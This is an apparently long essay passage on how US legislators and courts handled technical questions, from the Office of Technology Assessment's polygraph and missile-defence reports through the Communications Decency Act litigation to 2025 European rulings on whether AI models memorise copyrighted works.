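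However, the act exempted government employers, so it did not restrict the agencies whose plans the office had examined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007), the National Academy of Sciences raised similar doubts about screening in 2002. The Energy Department continued to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause until 2006, twenty-three years after the office's report.

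### A shield against nuclear missiles

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against Soviet missiles, led to a much angrier dispute. In March 1983 he called for research that would eventually eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* reports that two Pentagon commissions then judged a defence in space viable. According to a press clipping held by the Reagan Library (2025), Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, publicly expressed confidence in its technology.

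The office expected Congress to ask about the plan and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study it. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

The plan depended on hitting missiles while their engines were still burning, when a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads, which may number ten. A typical engine burned for three to five minutes, but studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile could finish burning in less than a minute if its designers gave up a quarter of its payload. The Soviet Union could therefore take away most of the time available to the defence, and it could also attack the satellites or use decoys. None of the necessary weapons existed even in a laboratory,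 and Carter thought that building them would be easier than combining them into a system that could survive such countermeasures. He also noted that the administration had never said how good the defence had to be, so nobody could measure progress. He left open whether a partial defence might be worth having.

In June 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, alleging "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Critics also accused Carter of revealing classified information. John Gibbons, the office's director, sent the paper and the Pentagon's objections to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former under secretary of defense. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons to keep it in print, which he did.

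Warner argued that the reviewers were all unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes. A better objection is that Carter had thanked one of them, Kent, in the paper for helping with the research.

Warner also had a point about procedure. This was a background paper by a single consultant, so the board did not have to approve it. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that Gibbons could spend without the board's permission. Yet Gibbons read long passages from it to a Senate committee, and commentators treated it as the office's official view. Warner suggested that the office print an agency's comments as an appendix, as Congress's auditors did. That would have let members compare the Pentagon's objections with Carter's reasons.

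The Office of Technology Assessment published the full assessment in 1985. Carter served on its panel, as did an executive from Bell Labs and a director from Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Warner counted about four opponents of the plan for every sympathiser. The report concluded that the United States could not guarantee its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. Later in the decade, Christopher Cunningham reached a similar view of an interim version. He was a systems analyst at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that worked on the programme, and he calculated that the interim version would need 30,000 to 40,000 interceptors and that many missiles would still get through if the Soviets used decoys.

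The research continued despite this, and the government had spent about $30 billion on it by 1993. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), a sympathetic account, acknowledges that nobody ever deployed the system but credits it with preparing the way for today's missile defences. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could test Carter's judgment. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said in 2019 that the office's report could have saved taxpayers $25 billion, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

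### The Clipper chip

Clipper was a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies. The chip also sent an identifying signal with every call. Police with legal authority to listen could use the signal to find out which key they needed, then ask the two agencies for its parts.

The White House announced Clipper in April 1993 as "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" that would also meet the needs of police, according to the ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists. NIST, the federal standards agency, adopted the design as a voluntary standard and presented it as a way to balance privacy with lawful wiretaps. Officials were confident that people would trust the government with their keys, but many companies and civil liberties groups said they would not.

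The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) treated Clipper as part of a wider question about who should set encryption policy. It criticised the executive branch's closed decision-making and argued that Congress should play a larger role. Its options included reviewing the policy broadly, keeping some of the keys outside the executive branch, and setting criminal penalties for misusing them.

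Clipper was already in trouble when the report appeared in September 1994. A few months earlier, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had shown that a user could forge the identifying signal, which would keep the encryption but defeat the wiretap. In July Vice President Al Gore had told a member of Congress that the administration would look for alternatives to Clipper on computer networks. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. Blaze's experiment and the lack of buyers explain the retreat better than the office's report does.

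Congress did use the work, though. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked for more help preparing for hearings and legislation, which led to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1995), published the same month the office closed.

### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The office was an easy target because it already had critics.

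Some critics accused the Office of Technology Assessment of bias. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies always agreed with Senator Edward Kennedy, a prominent Democrat on its board. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". The suspicion persisted even though the board was split evenly between the parties, partly because committee chairs requested most of the studies and Democrats had chaired every House committee since the office began.

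Others said the office was too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. The delays were hard to fix because the panels and outside reviews that caught errors also took time. But the polygraph memorandum shows that the office could answer a narrow question within a year.

The main argument for closing the office was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said the Congressional Research Service and the auditors at the General Accounting Office could do the same work. He also admitted that the office had "done a good job".

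The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had defenders in both parties. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on its board, pointed out that 58 percent of its staff had doctorates in science or engineering. The General Accounting Office, where only 4 percent of staff had doctorates of any kind, relied on the OTA for the scientific parts of its studies. Representative Henry Hyde, another Republican, supported a plan to move a smaller version of the OTA into the Congressional Research Service, but the plan failed.

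The office's last full budget was $21.3 million. It could employ up to 143 permanent staff and also used many contractors. Congress gave it $3.6 million to close down and provided no money after February 1996, but never repealed the law that created it. Within months of the closure, Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, its first major attempt to regulate speech on the internet.

Congress seems to have closed the office to cut spending rather than because it had contradicted Reagan. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, did warn in 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office by taking up such partisan subjects. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked there, partly blames the missile defence reports. But in 1995 Morgan had said that the office was small and got lost in the rush to cut spending.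 The office's budget fits that explanation, since it grew from about $15 million in 1984 to $21.3 million in 1995, and after inflation it peaked in 1992. The dispute continued after the office closed, and in 2019 a Republican congressman was still citing Warner's paper against reviving it.

### Whether the office changed decisions

Most praise for the office comes from people who ran it, worked there or used its reports. Ryan Calo, a law professor, praises it in the Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025) for helping Congress early, before special interests had grown around a technology "like barnacles". Opponents in a debate often cited the same report, which suggests they considered it fair, but people can also cite a report to support a position they already hold. Evidence of influence would have to show that members voted against their earlier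 views after reading a report.

The polygraph memorandum comes closest, but the readers who mattered, the committee that requested it, had already concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that there was too little evidence for the polygraph. The confident readers were the Pentagon officials who wanted to expand testing, and they had not asked for the study and still believed in screening afterwards.

The office therefore seems to have corrected overconfidence mainly by helping people who already had doubts. This fits Mosher's argument that members of Congress needed more confidence when facing agency witnesses. Such help can work when the doubters have the power to block a plan, as Congress did with the polygraph rules. Congress could also have refused to fund missile defence, but the president was committed to it and many members wanted it whatever the chances of a perfect shield.

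After 1995, Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. Members may not have relied heavily on the office, since they would otherwise probably have looked harder for a replacement. It is also possible that no other source gave them what the office had provided.

### The Government Accountability Office takes over

The General Accounting Office, which became the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, began assessing technologies for Congress in 2002. Its first study, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, drew on advice from 35 outside experts. It had produced only 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. By September 2025 the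 team had published almost 40 assessments, along with two-page guides to subjects such as AI agents and an annual report on emerging technologies.

The team answers part of Packard's argument, since auditors can evidently learn to do this work. But Michael McCord, who helped review Congress's needs in 2019, said the GAO is designed to examine what programmes have done, not to look ahead. The GAO also has no board of members from both parties to oversee each study. Kevin Kosar, who has long argued for reviving the old office, calls the team "better than nothing".

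The team depends on the budget of the GAO, which has other priorities. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's funding by about half. Gene Dodaro, the agency's head, warned that it would then have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and cut back its investment in science and technology.

### Parliamentary offices abroad

Other countries copied the American office and kept their versions. The German parliament has had one since 1990, run by a research institute in Karlsruhe. It published a study of ChatGPT and similar AI models about six months after ChatGPT's release, and Transformer describes the study as one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI. That speed weakens the argument that such an office must be too slow, but it does not show that the study changed what German legislators believed.

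Unlike the OTA, France's parliamentary office, founded in 1983, has deputies and senators lead the studies and present the reports themselves. That might do more to reduce overconfidence, because having to explain a subject tends to show people that they understand it less well than they thought. But it could also let politicians steer the conclusions.

### The attempts to bring the office back

Because the law is still in force, Congress could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out and gave the GAO an extra $40 million instead. Thirty-four House Democrats asked for $6 million again in May 2025.

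That would pay for only a small start. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who co-wrote the case for reviving it with Kosar, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center that Graves helped to write, recommends both a stronger GAO team and a new office, with different specialities.

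The latest bill, introduced on 29 October 2026, would create a Congressional Office of Technology but does not specify its funding. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill's sponsors are four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and its staff might include scientists on leave from universities or companies for up to a year.

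The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about delay, but it leaves little time for a panel of opponents to meet or for outsiders to review a draft. Quick answers would help a member who needs a fact before a vote. They would be less useful against a proposal like the polygraph plan, where the office had to read the research to learn that almost none of it dealt with screening.

Demand from members may be a harder problem for a new office than money or speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that the office will last only if members bring it their questions early and keep coming back. Sean Casten, one of the bill's sponsors, sounds like such a member. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), Casten says he is confident about energy technology but "cannot claim the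 same level of expertise" on cybersecurity or gene drives. A member who felt equally confident about all three would have less reason to consult the office.

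## The Communications Decency Act and the court that studied the internet

In June 1995, as Congress was moving to close the Office of Technology Assessment, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to punish people who made "indecent" material available to children online. The measure became law in February 1996 as the Communications Decency Act. Four months later, three federal judges blocked its main provisions after five days of hearings on how the internet worked. The Senate had considered the same technical questions without taking evidence on them before its vote.

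### How a student's study reached the Senate

The best-known number in the debate came from Martin Rimm, who had studied online pornography as an undergraduate in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Cyberporn study*, an article in the Columbia University magazine 21stC, the Georgetown Law Journal published Rimm's paper without peer review. Time magazine made it a cover story, and Rimm had agreed with both the magazine and the journal that nobody else could read the paper before publication.

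Senator Charles Grassley described the study to the Senate on 26 June 1995, the day the magazine came out. He was open to expert advice, and he sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment and defended it. In the speech, which the Congressional Record titled *Cyberporn*, Grassley (1995) said that the university had surveyed 900,000 images and that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic". He then repeated the figure and stressed that it did not come from a religious organisation.

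Rimm had measured something much narrower, and Grassley had merged two separate counts. One covered 917,410 pictures, stories, film clips and descriptions, mostly from adult bulletin boards, which were private computer services that customers dialled into and usually paid for. All were sexually explicit because that was what Rimm had set out to study. The 83.5 percent came from the other count, which covered Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups. In the groups where people stored pictures, that was the share of pictures that were pornographic.

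Time's article also reported that pornographic picture files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and that Usenet carried 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives 0.03 × 0.115 = 0.00345, or about a third of one percent of internet traffic. This estimate is rough because pictures take up more room than text, and it is a share of traffic, not of photographs. But Grassley's claim was not based on any measurement, because nobody had counted all the photographs on the internet.

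Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, marketing researchers at Vanderbilt University, published a long critique within days. They calculated from Rimm's own data that newsgroups with pornographic pictures accounted for less than half of one percent of the messages on the internet. They also objected that Rimm had mixed up findings about adult bulletin boards with findings about the internet, and had not described his methods well enough for anyone to check them. Some critics also got the source of Rimm's figure for the share of images that were pornographic wrong. 21stC attributes it to the adult bulletin boards, whereas Time and the study's abstract both connect it with Usenet. The abstract had already applied it too broadly, to all images posted there.

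Grassley could have found his mistake without an expert. He had the Time article printed in the Record after his speech, so the correct description of the 83.5 percent appears a few pages after the wrong one. When an inquiry began into whether Rimm and the faculty advisers had broken academic rules, Grassley took Rimm off the witness list for a July Judiciary Committee hearing.

Grassley stated the figure twice as fact, which looks like overprecision. But his use of the figure cannot explain the vote on the Communications Decency Act, because the Senate had passed the measure twelve days earlier. He was promoting his own bill.

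### A law without a hearing

James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had persuaded the Senate with pictures instead of statistics. According to the Time article that Grassley put in the Record, Exon asked a friend to download some of the most explicit images available, put the printouts in a blue folder and invited colleagues to look at them at his desk. The debate was televised, and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could call pro-pornography.

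The Act's two main offences were knowingly sending an "indecent" communication to someone under 18 and displaying "patently offensive" sexual material online in a way that made it available to someone under 18. Either could bring two years in prison. Speakers had a defence if they took reasonable and effective steps to keep children out, or required a credit card or an adult access code.

The Act's wording covered much more than pornography. A government witness later testified that Vanity Fair could be liable for posting its nude cover photograph of the actress Demi Moore online, even though the printed magazine was legal. Ennis, Kappler and colleagues (1997) describe this testimony in *Brief of Appellees American Library Association, et al*, written for the law's challengers.

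Congress held hearings on the larger telecommunications bill, but members added the indecency provisions to it afterwards, in committee or on the floor. The Supreme Court pointed this out in its 1997 ruling, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reproduces as *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA*. The Court also quoted Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly".

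Congress often skips hearings, so the lack of one is weak evidence of certainty. Exon's own account of the internet is more revealing. He told the Senate that he was probably one of its few members to have been on "the original Internet", meaning the amateur radio network he had joined at 16 or 17. He presented the Act as an extension of the rules on telephone sex lines, and Congress took the Act's definition of indecency from a case about a radio broadcast.

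This was another lay model built from older technologies. A radio broadcast can reach a child who has only turned a dial, and the operator of a telephone sex line can ask for a credit card number before playing the recording. The Act made sense if material on the internet reached children who had not looked for it, as on radio, and if the people who posted it could check who was receiving it, as the operator of a sex line can.

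Exon did accept some correction. His first version would have made internet providers criminally liable for any obscene message that passed through their systems, which would have put the whole network at risk. He and his co-sponsor, Dan Coats, changed that before the vote.

### How the judges tested the lawmakers' picture

President Bill Clinton signed the Act on 8 February 1996, and the ACLU sued the same day in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in Philadelphia. A coalition of libraries, publishers and companies, including America Online and Microsoft, filed a second suit. Three judges heard the two cases together. Their opinion, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Reno* (1996), contains 123 numbered findings of fact.

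The two sides began by agreeing on a set of facts, which Ennis and colleagues count at 356. The court used this agreement as the basis for its first 48 findings, which covered the history and technology of the internet. Although the government was defending the Act, it accepted that nobody administered the internet and that there was no central point from which anyone could block a website. The parties also agreed on 21 paragraphs describing filtering software, although they disputed how well it worked.

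Most witnesses then gave their main evidence in writing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained that this left the hearings, on 21 and 22 March and 1, 12 and 15 April, largely free for cross-examination. On the first day, according to a chronology by the ACLU (1997), Ann Duvall took the judges on a live tour of the internet and demonstrated SurfWatch, her company's program for blocking sites unsuitable for children.

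Cross-examination resembled Rozenblit and Keil's experiment on the illusion of explanatory depth, because witnesses had to explain how a proposal would work. Dan Olsen, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University and one of only two government witnesses, admitted that he knew about existing age-check services mainly from their advertisements. He had never used one, and could not say how many people had registered or how reliable the checks were.

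The judges published their factual findings separately from their legal reasoning and often named the witness they relied on. An opponent could therefore challenge one finding without attacking the whole judgment. The table compares the main beliefs behind the Act with what the judges found.

| Belief behind the Act | What the judges found in 1996 |
|---|---|
| Children come across sexual material without looking for it | Users seldom did, although a careless search could turn some up |
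| People who post material can tell adults from children | They could not by e-mail, newsgroup or chat room. Some websites could, but the cost was too high for many that charged nothing |
| American law can reach the source | Perhaps 40 percent or more of the content came from abroad |
| Parents cannot protect their children themselves | A reasonably effective way to do so would soon be widely available |

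The government's own witness, Air Force investigator Howard Schmidt, hurt its case most on the first point when he conceded that the "odds are slim" that a user would reach a sexually explicit site by accident.

The second belief mattered most, because the Act's defences depended on it. The judges examined each way of communicating in turn. Someone who posted to a newsgroup or mailing list could not know who would read the message, and Olsen agreed. A website could ask visitors to fill in a form, but people who published their pages through America Online or CompuServe could not use the program this required. Credit cards were little help, because Visa and Mastercard did not consider the internet secure enough, and a seller had to check each card by telephone.

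One witness paid a dollar for each age check. The Critical Path AIDS Project, which gave free advice on safer sex, had one full-time and one part-time employee and was receiving 3,300 hits a day. If only a tenth of those had come from new visitors, checking their ages at a dollar each would have cost about $10,000 a month.

Olsen proposed that people label indecent material with the tag "L18", so that software on a child's computer could block it. He had devised the tag for the hearing, in answer to an opposing expert. Nobody on the internet was using it, and no browser could recognise it. The scheme would also have required speakers all over the world to adopt the same label.

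On 11 June all three judges agreed to block the provisions. They had built up a detailed and mostly undisputed account of the internet without appointing a neutral expert. They could do so partly because both sides had experts and how the internet worked was public. The Wisconsin judges who asked how COMPAS worked, by contrast, were dealing with a company that would not disclose its formula.

The two sides were unevenly matched, though. The challengers had some of the largest internet companies on their side, whereas the government called two witnesses. Because the government had to justify restricting speech, gaps in its evidence counted against it. In several findings, the court said only that the government "offered no evidence" of a reliable way to screen for age. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't prove that no such way existed. The case does show how to expose mistaken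 beliefs before a decision. It can't show that the hearings reduced anyone's overconfidence, because no one knows what the judges believed about the internet beforehand.

### How the Supreme Court used the findings

The government appealed, but Ennis and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the government had not challenged any of the findings. The Court ruled on 26 June 1997, applying strict scrutiny, which allows a law to restrict speech because of its content only if the law serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive method would serve that interest.

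The findings supported each stage of the reasoning. The government wanted the looser standard that courts apply to broadcasting. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that online material, unlike a broadcast, does not arrive uninvited. The government also argued that the Act's defences left adults free to speak. But if most speakers could not check ages, they could not use those defences, and the Act amounted to a ban on speech that adults had a right to receive. Stevens cited the finding on parental software as evidence that a less restrictive method would soon exist.

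In holding that the Act was not narrow enough, the U.S. Supreme Court also gave weight to Congress's failure to make detailed findings about the Act's particular problems or even hold hearings on them. The Court might have deferred more to a legislature that had taken evidence, so lawmakers have a practical reason to seek advice even when they feel sure.

Six justices, including Clarence Thomas, joined Stevens's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissented in part. According to the encyclopedia article *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the two agreed with the decision only "as of 1997". They thought Congress might be able to create adult zones on the internet once the technology for checking ages arrived.

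### What happened to the findings as the internet changed

The judges in Philadelphia were careful to tie their technical findings to the present, writing that age checks were impossible with "current technology" and that verifying a credit card online was "not now technically possible". Their one important forecast was that parents would soon have reasonably effective software.

The Supreme Court took these limits into account when it considered Congress's next attempt, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. In 2004 it kept that law on hold but noted that the factual record was more than five years old and no longer matched current technology. It sent the case back to the trial court, which took new evidence in 2006. The new evidence did not change the result, and the trial court struck the law down in 2007.

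A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can show government identification, or the site can rely on records such as past transactions. At least 21 other states have similar laws. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the requirement in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

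Thomas, now writing for the majority, described the earlier cases as coming from "the dawn of the internet age". Smartphones and instant streaming had since given teenagers access to video almost anywhere. He called it "misleading in the extreme" to assume that those decisions covered the Texas law just because they too concerned the internet. His main argument, however, was the legal one that the earlier laws had banned speech for adults as well as children, whereas Texas only asked adults to prove their age. He therefore applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny.

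Thomas did rely on old facts where they helped Texas. He cited the 1997 opinion to show that commercial pornographers were already checking credit cards, and a 1999 finding that users of tens of thousands of pornographic sites proved their age with a copy of a passport or driving licence. Using only some of the old findings was not necessarily inconsistent, because evidence that a method works usually stays good as technology improves, while evidence that no method works can be out of date within a year. Most of the 1996 findings on age checks were evidence that no method worked.

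Other findings are harder to judge. In 1996 the judges thought that a child needed "some sophistication" and some ability to read to find anything online, which is no longer true of a child with a tablet. Blackburn's casenote *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* cites an estimate that 68.4 percent of adolescents have been exposed to online pornography. That figure does not separate accidental exposure from deliberate searches, so it cannot show whether users still seldom come across such material by chance.

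Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by two other justices. The majority had claimed that the internet had changed too much for the old precedents to apply, and Kagan called that claim "mistaken" in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF. A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, explains that she would have kept strict scrutiny because the Texas law burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on its content. That reasoning does not depend on the technology people use to get online. She thought Texas might still pass the test, but took no position on whether it had.

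Later readers can therefore turn careful findings into overconfident claims. The 1996 judges attached a date to their findings, and a lawyer who cites *Reno* for the proposition that websites cannot check ages drops that date. A reader who turns "the government offered no evidence" into "it cannot be done" makes a similar mistake. Kagan handles this better than the majority because she keeps the legal standard fixed and asks for current evidence when applying it. Thomas treated changes in technology as a reason to doubt that the old standard applied at all. He also had less evidence about the current internet than the judges in Philadelphia had about the internet of 1996. The Harvard comment notes his statistic that 95 percent of American teenagers have access to a smartphone, which shows how easily they can get online but not how many of them an age check would stop.

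### Whether better facts would have changed the votes

A defender of the senators could say that they understood enough. Both sides in the court case agreed that the internet contained sexually explicit material, and Exon's blue folder was full of real examples. The moral aim of protecting children from it does not depend on whether the true figure is 83.5 percent or a third of one percent. Even the justices who struck down the Act accepted that the aim was compelling. On this view, the senators were acting on moral principle, and a hearing would have made little difference.

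The history of the bill gives this argument some support. In the week before Grassley's speech, Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, called Exon's measure "clearly a violation of free speech". Yet in February 1996 the House he led passed it by 414 votes to 16, as part of a telecommunications law that most members wanted for other reasons. Some of them must have doubted that the indecency provisions would survive in court. Their votes are poor evidence of what they believed about the internet, and can be explained without ignorance or overconfidence. Leahy, one of only five senators to vote no, considered the law too broad, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union (1997)*.

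The argument does not hold for the text of the Act, however. Congress wrote in a defence based on credit card verification, and whether a website can verify a card is a technical question that a moral objection to pornography cannot settle. Exon also told the Senate that the measure respected constitutional rights. The defence and his claim make sense only if he and his colleagues believed that speakers could keep children out without silencing themselves. A single hearing with an engineer from an online service would probably have shown that most could not. Senators might still have voted for a law, but they would have had reason to write it differently.

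Congress tried again in 1998 with a law that applied only to material posted for commercial purposes and replaced "indecent" with a narrower definition of what was harmful to minors. Both changes answered objections that the courts had raised to the first Act. The courts still blocked the law, because the government had not shown that filtering software would protect children less well than the law would.

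## Whether an AI model contains copies: courts in Munich and London

In November 2025 two European courts had to decide what an AI model contains, a harder subject than the internet, which the judges in Philadelphia could watch someone use in their courtroom. On 4 November the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o did contain copies of nine German song lyrics. The rulings seem to contradict each other, which suggests that at least one court was too sure of a lay understanding of how AI models store data.

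### How training changes a model

Models like these consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each weight controls how strongly one part of the network affects another. The weights start out random, and training changes them in small steps.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London quotes a description of how Stable Diffusion is trained and generates images. A program converts each training image to a compressed form and adds random noise to it. The network then predicts the noise. The program calculates which small change to the weights would have improved the predictions for a batch of images, makes that change and moves on to the next batch. When a user types a request, the trained model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

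A language model learns from text in a similar way. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. To answer a question, the trained model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

A single image or sentence has little effect on the weights, because each update combines the effects of a whole batch of examples. The weights change most when many examples push them in the same direction, so the model usually learns general patterns, such as grammar or the look of a beach. But a lyric that appears on hundreds of websites also pushes the weights the same way each time, and the model may learn to reproduce it.

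### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation means that a model retains part of its training data in a form from which someone can reproduce it. The experts in the London case agreed that a network can do this while also learning general patterns, using most of its weights for the patterns and some for individual examples. They thought the main cause was duplication, where the same item appears many times in the data or the developer trains the model on the same data too many times.

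The simplest test is to ask the model for a work and compare the answer with the original. The Munich judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), accepts this method if the work was in the training data, the prompt is simple and the text is long enough. It also describes a method that works without access to the training data, which is to measure how certain the model is of each token. Models are usually much surer of text they have memorised. One measure of this is perplexity:

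perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens in a passage. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty. The table applies the formula to a 25-word passage, the length of one chorus in the Munich case, and treats each word as one token.

| Probability of each correct word | Perplexity | Chance of producing the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
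| 99 percent | 1.01 | 78 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.11 | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.00 | 1 in 34 million |

A model that regularly produces the passage must assign a probability of nearly 100 percent to every word. But a model that assigns 90 percent to each correct word will usually make a mistake somewhere, even though it has retained most of the passage. A garbled answer therefore doesn't prove that the work is missing from the weights.

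It is harder to say how much a model memorises in total. The Munich court cited a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found more than 600 word-for-word matches between the outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its training data. OpenAI confirmed the matches. A second team reported in 2023 that it had extracted a considerable amount of training data from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such studies prove that memorisation happens, but the number of matches depends partly on how extensively researchers search. In the Munich case, the claimant said that models memorise at least 1 percent of their training data, while OpenAI called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug". Both descriptions could fit the same model, because 1 percent is a small share but would amount to ten billion words if the training data contained a trillion. The court did not decide what share of their training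 data the models memorise.

Thomas Brox, an expert in the London case, gave figures that set an upper limit on what Stable Diffusion could store. One dataset used in its training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, or about a 64,000th as much. The weights therefore cannot hold all the images, but they could hold some. If the dataset contained five billion images, a 64,000th of it would be nearly 80,000 images, although storing those would leave no room for anything else. Text needs much less space. The 25-word chorus has only about 130 characters, so more than 300 such choruses would fit in the 44,000 bytes that the average image takes up.

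Saying that a model "stores the data" suggests that it contains a file someone could find and delete, but OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody can yet make a trained model unlearn a particular text. The claim that a model "only learns patterns" is true of most of the training data, but a pattern can be so specific that the model can reproduce a whole chorus from it.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

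Getty Images, which licenses millions of photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main copyright claims by the end of the trial. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the images Getty complained of.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty argued that the weights were such an article because the training involved copying its photographs. It did not argue that the model was a copy or contained any copies.

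Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be something intangible, such as a downloaded file. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. Getty relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that had held a copy for only a short time. Smith thought that case weakened Getty's argument, because the chip had been an infringing copy only while it held a copy of the work, and in her view the model's weights had never held one.

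Getty won part of its trade mark claim because the model sometimes generated new images with Getty's watermark on them. Getty puts its watermark on every picture on its websites, so the watermark probably appeared in the training data far more often than any one photograph. The watermark shows that something can be both a general pattern in the data and a recognisable copy.

Getty's main objection to Smith's reading was that a developer could copy works abroad and then bring the benefits into Britain. Smith answered that Parliament had written the law to stop people dealing in copies, and that it did not cover a model that was not a copy. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that British law gives developers less freedom to copy works for data analysis than the law in some other countries does. This protects photographers in principle, but it also encourages developers to train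 abroad, where photographers cannot use British law against them.

In her judgment, Smith called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived". Six weeks later, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she let Getty appeal because its case had "a real prospect of success" and reasonable lawyers might differ. She seems to have been less sure than her first statement sounds, which is a reason not to judge a judge's confidence by the tone of a judgment.

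### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a song were, and it answered with recognisable parts of all nine.

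OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up some of the chatbots as experts in song lyrics. To show how a user can steer a model, OpenAI produced a riddle with 13 questions whose answers together made up lines from two of the songs. One question asked for another way of saying "without breath", and another for the result of six times six.

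The court thought, probably rightly, that the riddle helped GEMA more than OpenAI. In the riddle, the user supplied a clue for almost every word, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied little more than a title. The model did not search the web, and chance was very unlikely to produce so much matching text, so the weights were the only plausible source for the rest of the lyric.

OpenAI also argued that nobody could point to a set of weights that represented a particular lyric, and that word probabilities arise only when the model processes a prompt. The court held that this did not matter. EU law covers copying "in any form", and German courts treat something as a copy if it physically fixes a work so that people can perceive it, with or without a device. An MP3 file discards part of the original sound and is still a copy. Some JPEG files scatter an image's information throughout the file. The court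 said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail, because the lyrics were in the model in a reproducible form.

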